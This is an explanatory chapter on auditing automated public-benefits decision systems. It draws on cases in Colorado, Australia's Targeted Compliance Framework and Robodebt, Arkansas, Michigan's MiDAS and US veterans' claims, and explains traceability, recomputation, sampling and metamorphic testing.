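Colorado's benefits system is an early example of programmers mistranslating rules. In 2004, the state introduced software to decide who qualified for medical assistance, food stamps and other benefits. The law professor Danielle Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law contained. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law.

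Citron blamed the translation partly on programmers' lack of training in benefits policy and partly on the temptation to reduce a complicated rule to yes-or-no questions. She argued that programmers who alter a rule this way are making policy. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect, but nobody outside the project could comment on the limits for cancer patients.

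Those limits had no legal source, so an auditor who asked for the legal source of each condition in the code would have found them. Testing whether the software ran as programmed would not have exposed them.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Software can also become wrong without being changed. Australia pays income support to unemployed people if they complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the software, while Services Australia pays the benefits and investigates the most serious failures.

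A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason can receive a demerit point. After five demerits, and two reviews of whether the person can meet the requirements, the job seeker enters the "Penalty Zone". There, the job seeker loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After a third, the payment is cancelled, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

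Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required the department's secretary to impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. In practice, an official at Services Australia considered the excuse and recorded the failure, and the software then cancelled the payment. Parliament changed the section's wording from "must" to "may". The government's reason, given in the explanatory memorandum, was that a penalty might have no practical effect or might not be appropriate. For instance, someone might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day.

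Officials now had to ask whether cancellation was appropriate even when the person had no excuse. But nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded the failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated, and its report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) put the number of people affected at 964. A later count found 985 cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. This number is higher because some people lost their payments more than once.

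The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that these cancellations were contrary to law. If a statute gives officials a discretion, they have to consider using it. The software prevented them from doing so, and they did not consider it on their own initiative either. Unlike a court judgment, an ombudsman's opinion is not binding. Australian courts have yet to settle whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, but that question hardly matters here, because neither a person nor a program had exercised this one. As in *Accardi*, it did not matter that an official might have reached the same result lawfully.

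The department had noticed the new word, but it told the investigators that it had planned no changes because the amendments were meant to "better reflect existing practice". Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. It raised no further concerns after the department assured it that existing processes would stay the same.

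Routine checks missed the problem for similar reasons. The department tested its software against its business rules, the written instructions programmers work from. Services Australia checked whether individual decisions were supported by legislation, but assumed that the automatic step was. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance recommends that testing start from the legislation.

A traceability table would have led staff from the amended section to the code that cancelled payments. That might not have been enough, because staff who believed nothing needed to change could have written that in the table. But they would have struggled to write an honest test for the new wording. The obvious test case is a job seeker who has no excuse but whose payment should continue because cancelling it would be inappropriate, and the software could not produce that result.

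Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear in September, but thought the draft advice gave the department enough reason to stop well before July.

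The report made seven recommendations to the two agencies:

- Keep the cancellations paused until the policies, procedures and software comply with the law.
- Adopt the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that Parliament had required in 2022.
- Give staff who work on new legislation a short guide to their roles, including who checks its effect on automated systems.
- Train decision-makers and policy staff every year in making lawful decisions, including the use of discretion.
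- Check continually that the compliance framework follows law and policy.
- Plan how to find errors, measure their scale and put them right, if necessary for many people at once.
- Quickly correct automated decisions that could harm vulnerable people, and inform the Ombudsman promptly.

Both agencies accepted them, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), a press release.

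### What Deloitte could not assure

In December 2024 the department had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the whole framework. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the firm was to examine whether the policies, business rules and software carried out the law and government policy, identify urgent risks, compare the software with other large public systems, judge how well the department supervised the framework, and recommend changes. Its staff read legislation and internal documents, interviewed officials, analysed the code and looked at similar programmes elsewhere.

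Deloitte had a restricted view of the older code and no access to live data, and the department lacked full documentation of how the software reached decisions. The firm gave no legal opinions and noted that its review was not an audit under Australian auditing standards.

Deloitte said it could give no assurance about the integrity of the software's decisions, the department's policies and business rules, or its arrangements for supervising the framework. This is weaker than finding the decisions wrong, but it is serious for a system that can stop someone's income. The main reason was that nobody could trace the business rules to the legislation. The rules also mixed legal conditions with instructions that only kept the software running. Programmers had spent years inserting fixes directly into the code, leaving thousands of lines that were duplicated, contradictory or needlessly complex.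 There was no map of how the parts fitted together, so every change meant searching several databases by hand.

The department had acknowledged three faults that affected at least 1,326 people, and called them "IT defects". Deloitte disagreed with the label for two of them, in which the code had worked as designed since 2018 but the designers had translated the policy badly. Programmers introduced the third fault in February 2024 while repairing an earlier one. Deloitte dates the discovery of the largest problem, which affected 1,165 people, to July 2023. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in April 2020 the department's IT team had already identified an error estimated to affect the same number of people.

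Deloitte also calculated an error rate below 0.01% by comparing those 1,326 people over five years with the more than 640,000 cases that the system processed each month. It contrasted this with rates of 5% to 6.5% for manual data processing, and concluded that the errors did not justify suspending the whole framework. Deloitte's rate is of little use for judging whether the penalties were lawful, because it counts only known defects and so leaves out all 964 people whose payments the software cancelled exactly as its business rules required. The denominator also includes a huge number of cases in which nobody faced cancellation. The Ombudsman's finding covered every cancellation under section 42AF(2) during the period, so the error rate for those decisions was 100%.

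### The review's own errors

Deloitte's Final Report, dated 4 July 2025, needed corrections to its references. It cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that apparently does not exist, and an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. On 22 August, the department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw (2025), emailed Deloitte a journalist's questions about the references and requested an urgent response.

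Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance that its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to complete and format citations. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Staff had also used the tools to shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's court case over a Robodebt debt, and the published summary contained errors. The employment department had agreed to a separate ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the code. But Rishniw objected that Deloitte had never told the department that AI caused the faulty references. She demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte refunded it, according to Compliance Week's *AI hallucinations in Deloitte Australia report highlight important role for compliance*.

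On 26 September 2025, Deloitte issued corrected editions that fixed the references and the court summary. The Final Report now disclosed the use of AI to analyse the code. The firm said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised on its behalf and admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another corrected edition, dated 3 February 2026, without identifying the errors.

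The false references weaken the parts of the review that rest on academic literature, such as its comparison with good regulatory practice. They are weaker evidence against the analysis of the code, which relied on internal documents and interviews that outsiders can't inspect. The Ombudsman's separate investigation supports the most serious conclusion, that the software ignored a discretion required by law. Still, a specification is largely a collection of quotations from legal sources. An auditor who gets a court case wrong could easily also get a rule wrong, so someone has to compare every row of the specification with the official text.

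### What has happened since

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published in December, dealt mainly with compensation and with the private companies that supervise job seekers. The Ombudsman found that First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost payments unlawfully, compared with an average of 16% of the people using the relevant employment service. By 1 December the department had recommended compensation in 651 cases and repaid 604 people a total of about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,445 each. The department was offering this money only to people who would have kept their payments if officials had used their discretion lawfully. By the department's assessment, lawful use of that discretion would have changed the result for about two thirds of those affected.

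The Commonwealth Ombudsman nevertheless found the approach unfair, because people had to find old records to claim for further losses that the agencies had caused. Communication was also poor. In February 2025, months after the department had paused cancellation decisions, Services Australia was still warning a job seeker that the next failure might lead to cancellation. The department accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government also announced A$44 million for repairing the system and for human decision-makers.

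DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan (2026), promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused penalties would return only once he was satisfied that the software and the decision-making followed the law. On 26 October 2026, DEWR restored its powers to cancel payments when someone fails to re-engage within four weeks and to suspend payments when someone refuses work. Cancellations under section 42AF(2) remain paused. DEWR expects the remaining powers to return in early 2027. It has begun inviting people to claim compensation for non-financial as well as financial losses. It has consulted the public on a draft Digital Protections Framework but has not adopted it, more than four years after Parliament required it.

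The Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other organisations objected to the restart in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. They said the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions, and that it had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the rules now returning. One of the groups, the campaigning organisation Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. This doesn't contradict the Ombudsman's figure of 964, which covers only one section of the Act. DEWR says it is testing, documenting and mapping "end to end" every process that might affect someone's payment. If it published the result, outsiders could check whether each step has a legal basis.

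### Robodebt and the choice of standard

Australia had already had a much larger failure, known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records. Where the system lacked details of someone's actual earnings, it spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had reported, the government could demand money back.

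But the law based benefits on each fortnight's income. Suppose someone was out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reported no income and received benefits, then found a job paying 2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging makes it look as though this person earned 1,000 every fortnight and concealed it while unemployed. The contractor's housing-grant program makes the same error when it averages income over a year.

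In Amato's case in 2019, the government conceded that a debt calculated by averaging was invalid. In July 2023, a royal commission on the scheme reported that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did". The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes this finding in the report on the cancellations.

Robodebt had ordinary faults, but its designers intended the averaging. An auditor who compared the software with its design documents would have found that it largely worked as designed. They would also have passed the automatic cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, since the department had meant to carry on as before. Neither system complied with the legislation, although this was true of the cancellations only from April 2022. In Colorado, by contrast, the programmers departed from the policies they were supposed to translate into code.

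The legislation isn't a sufficient standard either. In September 2024 an official at the department decided to pause cancellations under another section of the Act, 42AM, but the system cancelled another 45 people's payments. Those cancellations went against the department's decision, even if the Act allowed them. An auditor would need to record the designer's instructions, the department's later decisions and the law separately, and say which of them a cancellation had broken. A single verdict of "working as intended" would have falsely reassured the public about Robodebt, which was unlawful.

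### When the standard is weak

A system that meets its standard may still be unreliable if the standard is too weak. Jin, Asemota and colleagues studied this problem in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, using probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use when a DNA sample contains material from several people. The software estimates how much more likely the evidence would be if a suspect had contributed to the sample than if the suspect had not. This estimate can help convict someone, so it is important to know which samples are too small or too mixed for the software to handle.

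Jin and colleagues compared ASB 018, an American standard for testing this software, with five audit reports. The standard's drafters expected laboratories to look for conditions in which the software fails and restrict its use accordingly, but the wording allowed a laboratory to comply without setting such limits. Jin and colleagues traced this and other gaps to vague requirements and undefined terms. A laboratory could therefore truthfully tell a court that its software had passed an audit under a recognised standard, without being able to say when the software should not be used.

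The five reports show that the wording permits the problem, which is what matters to an auditor deciding whether to rely on a standard. They are too few to show how common the problem is among laboratories.

An auditor in this position should report compliance and adequacy separately. Under compliance, the auditor lists what the standard requires and says whether the operator did it. Under adequacy, the auditor describes a test that would serve the standard's stated purpose and gives the result. For genotyping software, that could mean running progressively harder samples with known contributors and reporting where the answers become unreliable. The auditor should choose the threshold for "unreliable" before seeing the results and say that it is the auditor's own, because the operator never promised to meet it.

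If a city promises to decide housing-grant applications "promptly", the auditor can report, for example, that half the applicants waited more than seven weeks and that most people would not call this prompt. But the auditor should not report that the city broke a 30-day limit if it never announced one. The city should instead commit to a specific time limit, which the next auditor can test.

### Rules that call for judgment

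A more basic objection is that nobody can write all of the law as code. Legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" because they can't foresee every case, and these words leave officials some discretion. Citron argued in 2008 that agencies should not automate decisions that depend on this kind of discretion. Huggins, Bellamy and colleagues warn in *Constructing digital compliance* (2026) that turning regulations into code literally, without their context, gives incomplete and ineffective results. An auditor who needs a precise specification may replace the law with a cruder version and then blame officials for departing from it.

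That danger is real, but an auditor can leave some rules to judgment instead of turning them into calculations. The third row of the housing-grant table marks the hardship waiver as a matter of judgment, without defining hardship. The only test in that row is whether a caseworker made a decision before the city refused the grant. The auditor can also check whether the caseworker had the relevant documents, gave reasons where the rules require them, and could have chosen either outcome in the software.

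The Targeted Compliance Framework shows how much this limited approach can establish. An auditor could tell that the agencies had acted unlawfully without deciding which of the 964 people deserved to keep their payments, because the Act required someone to consider that question and nobody had.

When a system fails a test, its operator could claim that an ordinary rule, such as one that checks whether a payslip shows less than 2,000, is a matter of judgment. The auditor should accept that claim only if the source contains wording that gives discretion, such as "may" or "in the caseworker's opinion".

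Sometimes the table will show that officials have no discretion where they ought to have some. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Ombudsman criticised an Australian aged-care needs assessment system in which assessors could not change automated results, even when they considered them clinically inappropriate. Such a tool could still apply its formula perfectly to everyone. If the governing rules leave no room for an assessor's opinion, the auditor should say so, but only the government or Parliament should change them.

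It is harder to tell whether an official who had discretion actually used it. Suppose caseworkers record "no hardship" on 1,200 housing-grant files, mostly within ten seconds of opening them. Every file passes the test in the table, but probably nobody read the claims. The auditor can find this out only by checking how long the caseworkers spent, how often they granted a waiver, and whether their written reasons mention anything specific to the household.

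## Recomputing past decisions from the records

Once an auditor has a specification, they can apply it to the facts of each past case and compare the result with the one the applicant received. This is recomputation, and it has six steps:

1. Obtain the decision records and every version of the rule that was in force during the period.
2. Test the records for gaps.
3. Write an independent version of the rule from the specification.
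4. Run it on every record and list the mismatches.
5. Sort the mismatches by cause.
6. Check a sample of the inputs against the outside world.

### What a decision record has to contain

A decision record holds everything that went into one decision. Take the household that applied for the housing grant on 10 June with an income of 1,900, after an official had quietly lowered the limit to 1,800:

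| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Income for June: 1,900, with a copy of the payslip |
| Rule version | Program 3.2 |
| Settings | Income limit: 1,800 |
| Output | Refusal |
| Time | 10 June, 09:15 |
| Human changes | None |

With this record, an auditor can quickly explain the refusal. The program and the income figure were correct, but someone had changed the limit. If the city had kept everything except the settings, the auditor would have seen a correct program refuse a qualifying household for no apparent reason. Programmers often keep such limits in a separate file so that staff can change them easily, and an archive of the code may not include that file.

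The auditor needs the version of the program that made each decision. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) updates one of its claims tools every six to eight weeks, according to GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). A year's decisions could therefore come from six or more versions, and testing the current one would reveal little about a refusal made months earlier.

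Announced rules also change. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that at least 7,900 automated decisions lacked the long written explanation that VA's manual required. The office, VA's internal watchdog, told officials this in March 2025, and VA removed the requirement from the manual that month. The inspector general still counted the earlier decisions as deficient, and rightly, because otherwise an operator could excuse any breach by rewriting the rule afterwards.

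The auditor looks for gaps by comparing the records with a count that someone else kept. If the city's post room logged 10,240 applications and the city hands over 10,000 decision records, each of the 240 missing applications either was never decided or had its record lost. Skipped application numbers and days with no decisions are also warning signs. The missing cases may be the ones that went wrong. U.S. Medicine reports that VA was preparing to settle a class action alleging that a computer error had closed thousands of benefits appeals. An auditor who looked only at appeals that VA had decided would have missed them.

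An operator can also alter a record without leaving a gap, unless the system makes later changes detectable. Some laws require operators to keep logs, but an auditor often has to work with whatever records survive.

### What source code shows

People who distrust a system often ask for its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. The code can reveal conditions that past decisions would not, such as a waiver for applicants from two named streets when none have applied yet.

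Kroll and colleagues point out that most people cannot read source code, and that even experts often struggle to predict from the code what a program will do. If a system learned its rule from data, the code may show only the learning method. Even clear code does not show whether the city ran that version, which limit an official had set, what income figure the program read, or whether a clerk later changed the result.

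Code is more useful once the auditor has mismatches to explain. It also helps the auditor choose what to test, because each "if" in the program marks a group of applicants that it treats differently.

### Writing the rule a second time

The auditor, or a programmer working for the auditor, writes the second version from the traceability table without looking at the contractor's code. Someone who has read that code might copy its mistakes, such as averaging income over twelve months. If an AI model writes the second version, it shouldn't be given the contractor's code either. If the traceability table lists two readings of a rule, the auditor needs a version for each reading.

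In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2020), Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic used a second version of the rules to test a benefits screening tool. Such tools tell American households whether they are likely to qualify for help with food, housing or healthcare before they fill in the full application. A mistaken "no" may discourage a family that is entitled to help from applying, and it is hard to contest because an unofficial answer leaves no paper trail.

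Escher and Banovic had no past decisions to recompute, so they generated new ones. They created test households modelled on census data and wrote a program that answered the tool's questions for each household and recorded the results. They then translated the official eligibility guidelines into code and looked for households on which their code and the tool disagreed. This exposed major errors, each with an example household that anyone could use to reproduce it.

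If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, so the auditor has to check the disagreement against the guidelines before blaming the operator. Test households can cover situations that no real applicant has been in, but they can't show that an official changed the limit in June or approved a cousin's file by hand. An auditor who can get real records should therefore use both.

To sort the mismatches in the housing-grant records, the auditor reruns the city's archived program with the recorded inputs and settings, then changes one thing at a time.

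| Cause | How the auditor recognises it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The archived program gives the wrong result even with the announced settings | It averages income over twelve months |
| Settings | The result becomes correct when the auditor restores the announced limit | An official lowered the limit to 1,800 |
| Human change | The archived program gives the correct result, but the household received a different one | The deputy director had a cousin's file approved |
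| Data | Both versions agree, but the income figure is false | The program misread a bank statement |

False data is the exception, because the recomputed decision will match the original if both use the same false figure. The auditor can find the error only by checking the figure itself.

People can cause large breaches of procedure. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) began with a tip that a manager in Philadelphia had let an employee "blindly" approve hundreds of disability decisions a day without the required reviews. An auditor who tested only VA's software would have missed this. Timestamps in the decision records would be a better clue, because nobody can properly review hundreds of disability files in a day.

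### Arkansas's home-care hours

A coding error can look like a harsh policy, as it did in Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, which had largely been up to nurses. The software used an assessor's answers to place each person in a group, and each group received a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Raji and colleagues mention her among people seriously harmed by faulty systems.

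Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several people whose hours the state had cut. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the case revealed two mistakes. The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly reducing their hours.

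Each person saw only a new number of hours and could not tell whether it came from a mistake or from the state's policy. An auditor with all the records and an independent version of the grouping rules would have found repeated mismatches among people with the same diagnosis.

Recomputation would not have caught every error. An assessor using this same system recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, and both versions of the rules would have produced the same hours from that answer.

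### How many inputs to check

The auditor's program recomputes all 10,000 housing-grant decisions, which takes only seconds. Checking the inputs is slower, because someone has to find the original payslip or telephone an employer. The auditor therefore checks the inputs for only a random sample of decisions.

Suppose first that the auditor checks *n* random files and finds no wrong decisions. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, each file would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all *n* were right would be 0.99ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

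0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor needs 299 files. If the decisions in all 299 are right, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a sample with no errors would turn up less than one time in twenty. Even then, as many as 99 of the 10,000 households could have received a wrong decision. To support a rate below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 files with no errors.

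Suppose the program misreads one bank's statements and wrongly refuses 500 households, as in the earlier example. If the city stored only the misread figures, the auditor's version will use them too and reproduce all 500 refusals. But when the auditor compares 300 random files with the original statements, about 15 should turn out to be wrong.

Fifteen errors in 300 give an estimated error rate of 5%. Another random sample might easily have contained 10 or 20 errors, so the auditor should also report a range. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives roughly 3% to 8% at 95% confidence, or about 300 to 800 households.

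The auditor can then replace the estimate with an exact count, because a program, unlike a clerk, repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur. If all 15 wrong decisions involve statements from one bank, the auditor can pull every file with a statement from that bank and count the 500 wrong refusals. This also identifies the households the city owes money to.

A sample of complaints or appeals can't replace a random sample of decisions. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) reports that a federal court received more than 10,000 veterans' appeals in the 2025 fiscal year and that 9,600 of them contained errors. Veterans who are satisfied with a decision have no reason to appeal, so the error rate of roughly 96% among appeals can't be applied to all VA decisions. The figure is still a good reason to look for common faults in the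 appealed cases.

Sometimes an input is accurate but means something different to the office that receives it. Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had struggled to use one institution's records at another. They found that both institutions often followed their own rules correctly, and the failure lay in the connection between them. Auditing each institution separately can miss this. For the housing grant, the tax office might record wages in the month an employer pays them, while the city counts them in the month the worker earns them. Both offices would keep accurate records, yet someone could lose a grant in June because of wages earned in May. The auditor therefore has to check the figure against both the tax office's file and the meaning of income in the leaflet.

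### Rare faults and boundaries

A random sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects 20 of the 10,000 households. A sample of 300 covers 3% of the files, so each affected household has a 97% chance of being left out. The chance that the sample misses all 20 is about 0.97²⁰, or 54%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would need to check nearly 1,400 files.

Auditors can reduce their work by checking cases where faults are likely. These include cases near a boundary, such as incomes close to the limit or applications submitted just before midnight on the last day of a month. Faults are also likely in rarely used branches of a program, which programmers tend to test less thoroughly. An auditor can select every hardship claim, every household with a self-employed member, and a few files for each remaining branch.

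A system's average accuracy can hide a high error rate for one type of decision. MeriTalk describes an inspector general's report on VA software that processed claims for veterans' burial costs. The software correctly handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of payments for plots. But it improperly processed 79% of claims for the cost of transporting the body, an estimated 9,800 claims. It refused some of these when it should have passed them to an employee. An auditor who tested only burial allowances would have thought the system fairly reliable.

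Files chosen because they look risky will usually contain more errors than the rest, so the auditor should either leave them out of the estimate from the random sample or weight each file by how many others it represents.

### Tests that need no known right answer

An auditor may not know the right answer for a case, perhaps because the rule is so complicated that writing a second version would take months. The auditor can still test whether two answers relate as they should. For instance, if a household's income rises and nothing else changes, a refusal should never turn into a grant. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

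The contractor's original program would pass that test, because raising the income in any month can only raise the twelve-month average. So the auditor needs a second test, based on the promise in the leaflet that only income in the month of application counts. Changing the income in earlier months should not change the decision.

The program used average income over the year to refuse a grant to the household that lost a job. The auditor changes the household's income for the first ten months from 2,600 to 900 and runs the program again. The average is now 900, and the program approves the grant. The auditor can tell that one of the two decisions must be wrong without knowing which.

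Saeid Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used this approach in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2023). Most tax returns have no official correct answer to check the software's results against, so the researchers worked with legal and tax experts to turn guidance from the US tax authority into statements about how the tax results for similar taxpayers should compare. For example, US law gives blind taxpayers a larger standard deduction, so marking someone as blind should not increase the tax on an otherwise identical return.

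They then generated random pairs of taxpayers, ran them through an open-source tax program and looked for pairs that broke these statements. The faults they found included unreliable results when the amount due was close to zero, and eligibility conditions missing from updated versions of the program. The missing conditions show why an auditor should repeat the tests after every update.

Such tests can reveal a fault but can't show that a program is correct. For example, a program that refused every application would pass both housing-grant tests.

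### Michigan's fraud findings

The largest set of review figures comes from Michigan. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared what unemployed people had reported with information from employers. A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When the two differed, MiDAS sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If no reply arrived within ten days, it treated the person as having committed fraud, and the penalty could be four times the amount overpaid. MiDAS also spread wages from part of a quarter over the whole quarter, much as Robodebt later did with annual income.

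The figure of more than 20,000 false accusations comes from an early review, in which the agency looked at 22,427 automated findings of fraud and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, did not involve fraud. The agency published the results of a fuller review in August 2017:

| How the finding of fraud was made | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

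The total is about 44,000 wrong findings in less than two years. The agency was reviewing its own work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its mistakes. A person wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

As with Robodebt, the main fault was in the design, so rerunning MiDAS on its own records would probably have reproduced most of the findings. The designers treated a discrepancy or an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. Michigan law allowed the fraud penalty only for people who had deliberately misled the agency, so an auditor working from the statute would have looked for evidence of intent in each file.

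The lower error rate in the second row suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled clearer cases. An error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

### Automation errors in US veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates veterans for injuries and illnesses connected to their military service. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reported in November that employees blamed an automated tool meant to speed up claim reviews for mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to wrongful refusals. According to The War Horse, VA's Automated Decision Support covers more than 170 diagnostic codes. It is mainly meant to speed up evidence gathering, which VA's former director of benefits automation said accounted for about 86% of the time a claim was pending.

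VA responds to such criticism by saying that people make the decisions. Robert Orifici, its acting deputy chief information officer, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", FedScoop reported. This defence is weaker if the employee relies on evidence that the tool selected.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined an early version of the automation, which collected blood-pressure readings and summarized them for the employee deciding the claim. The inspector general found deficiencies in 37% of the first 30 summaries it checked and 57% of the next 30. Employees then decided more than a quarter of the 60 claims incorrectly. VA says it has improved the system since then, and a sample of 60 from 2023 can't show how well the much larger tool works now. Still,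 the findings show that an auditor has to compare the summaries with the medical files, because a decision can follow correctly from an incomplete summary.

VA also says its accuracy is rising, with about 83% of claims free of errors, up from around 79% in 2024. Its spokesman Quinn Slaven cited this improvement when NOTUS asked about mistakes. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits and evaluations for the inspector general, replied that VA uses a limited checklist, while her staff look for any departure from department policy or federal law. "We find a higher error rate," she said. Both may be right, since VA may be making fewer of the mistakes on its checklist, but the checklist doesn't cover others. VA's figures also include all claims, so they do not isolate the effect of automation.

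### What the inspector general found in 160 files

The inspector general's 2026 review of death benefits is much closer to a full recomputation. VA pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans who died because of their service. Its software reads the application and death certificate, applies fixed rules, and can grant the benefit and send the letter without human involvement. If it can't grant a claim, it passes the claim to an employee. Orifici's assurance about disability claims does not cover these automated grants.

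The inspector general's staff began with 8,488 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. They drew a random sample of 80 grants in which high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death, and another 80 from the rest. They sampled the blood pressure cases separately because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in them. They compared the computer data with each claim folder and found no discrepancies in names, file numbers, dates or claim types. Then they checked every decision against the law, the regulations and VA's manual.

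The auditors found nine decisions in which VA had paid the wrong amount or paid someone who had not been shown to qualify. Nine out of 160 is 5.6%, but that is not the right estimate of the error rate for all the decisions, because the sample deliberately overrepresented blood-pressure cases. Each sampled blood-pressure case represented about 12.5 of the roughly 1,000 in the population, while each of the other sampled cases represented about 89 decisions.

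With these weights, the best estimate was 418 wrong payments, or about 5% of the decisions within the review's scope, with a 90% confidence interval of 124 to 713. Because it had found only nine errors, the VA Office of Inspector General used a cautious lower limit in its main text and reported that "at least 2 percent" of decisions had led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Its best estimate of the amount was $6.7 million. The lower figures are hard for VA to dispute, but a reader could easily mistake them for the likely size of the problem.

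VA objected that the inspector general had not explained why blood-pressure claims were more prone to error. The inspector general replied that the review had not concluded that they were. The published numbers support that reply, because the error rates in the two samples were practically the same. The estimate of 418 fits only if five of the nine errors were in the blood-pressure sample of 80 and four were in the other sample of 80 (5 × 12.5 + 4 × 89 ≈ 418).

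None of the 160 decisions described the evidence as required, which was the most common fault and took no statistics to find. In addition, 145 of the letters did not list the findings in the survivor's favour. The evidence supported most of the grants, so many survivors received the right money with a defective explanation. Leaving out the favourable findings still matters, because VA must normally accept them in any later decision, and survivors can't easily rely on findings they haven't been told about. An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, but staff closed the report the same month without changing the software.

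VA's routine checks did not reliably catch these faults because the checklist for automated claims concentrated on whether the software had extracted the data, followed its own rules and correctly granted the benefit. It did not cover everything the law requires in a letter. VA replied that the checklists for manual claims look for human variation, which does not exist in automated processing. The lack of variation is a reason to check fewer automated files, but not to check fewer things in each file, because consistent software can make the same omission every time.

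VA also maintained that the decisions "comply with all legal requirements", although its staff had agreed with the findings about evidence and letters. It promised to improve the letters on a new software platform by 31 October 2026. The review covered only grants, so it could not find eligible survivors whose claims the software had passed to an employee who then refused them.

### When records are missing or withheld

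If some records are missing, an auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. Suppose the city can produce 9,400 of its 10,000 housing-grant records, and the auditor finds that 94 of those decisions, or 1%, were wrong. The error rate for all 10,000 decisions is then between 0.94%, if all 600 missing decisions were right, and 6.94%, if they were all wrong.

The auditor should report this range unless there is good evidence of why the records are missing. If a server failed on two ordinary days in March, the lost decisions were probably much like the others. The auditor should not assume this if the missing files are the ones the deputy director had opened. In both cases, the auditor can report that the city cannot account for 600 decisions, which is itself a breach of procedural regularity.

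When an operator has the records but refuses to release them, the auditor can't conclude that the decisions were wrong. But the operator shouldn't benefit from refusing, so the audit report should call the decisions "unverified" rather than say that the auditor found no errors.

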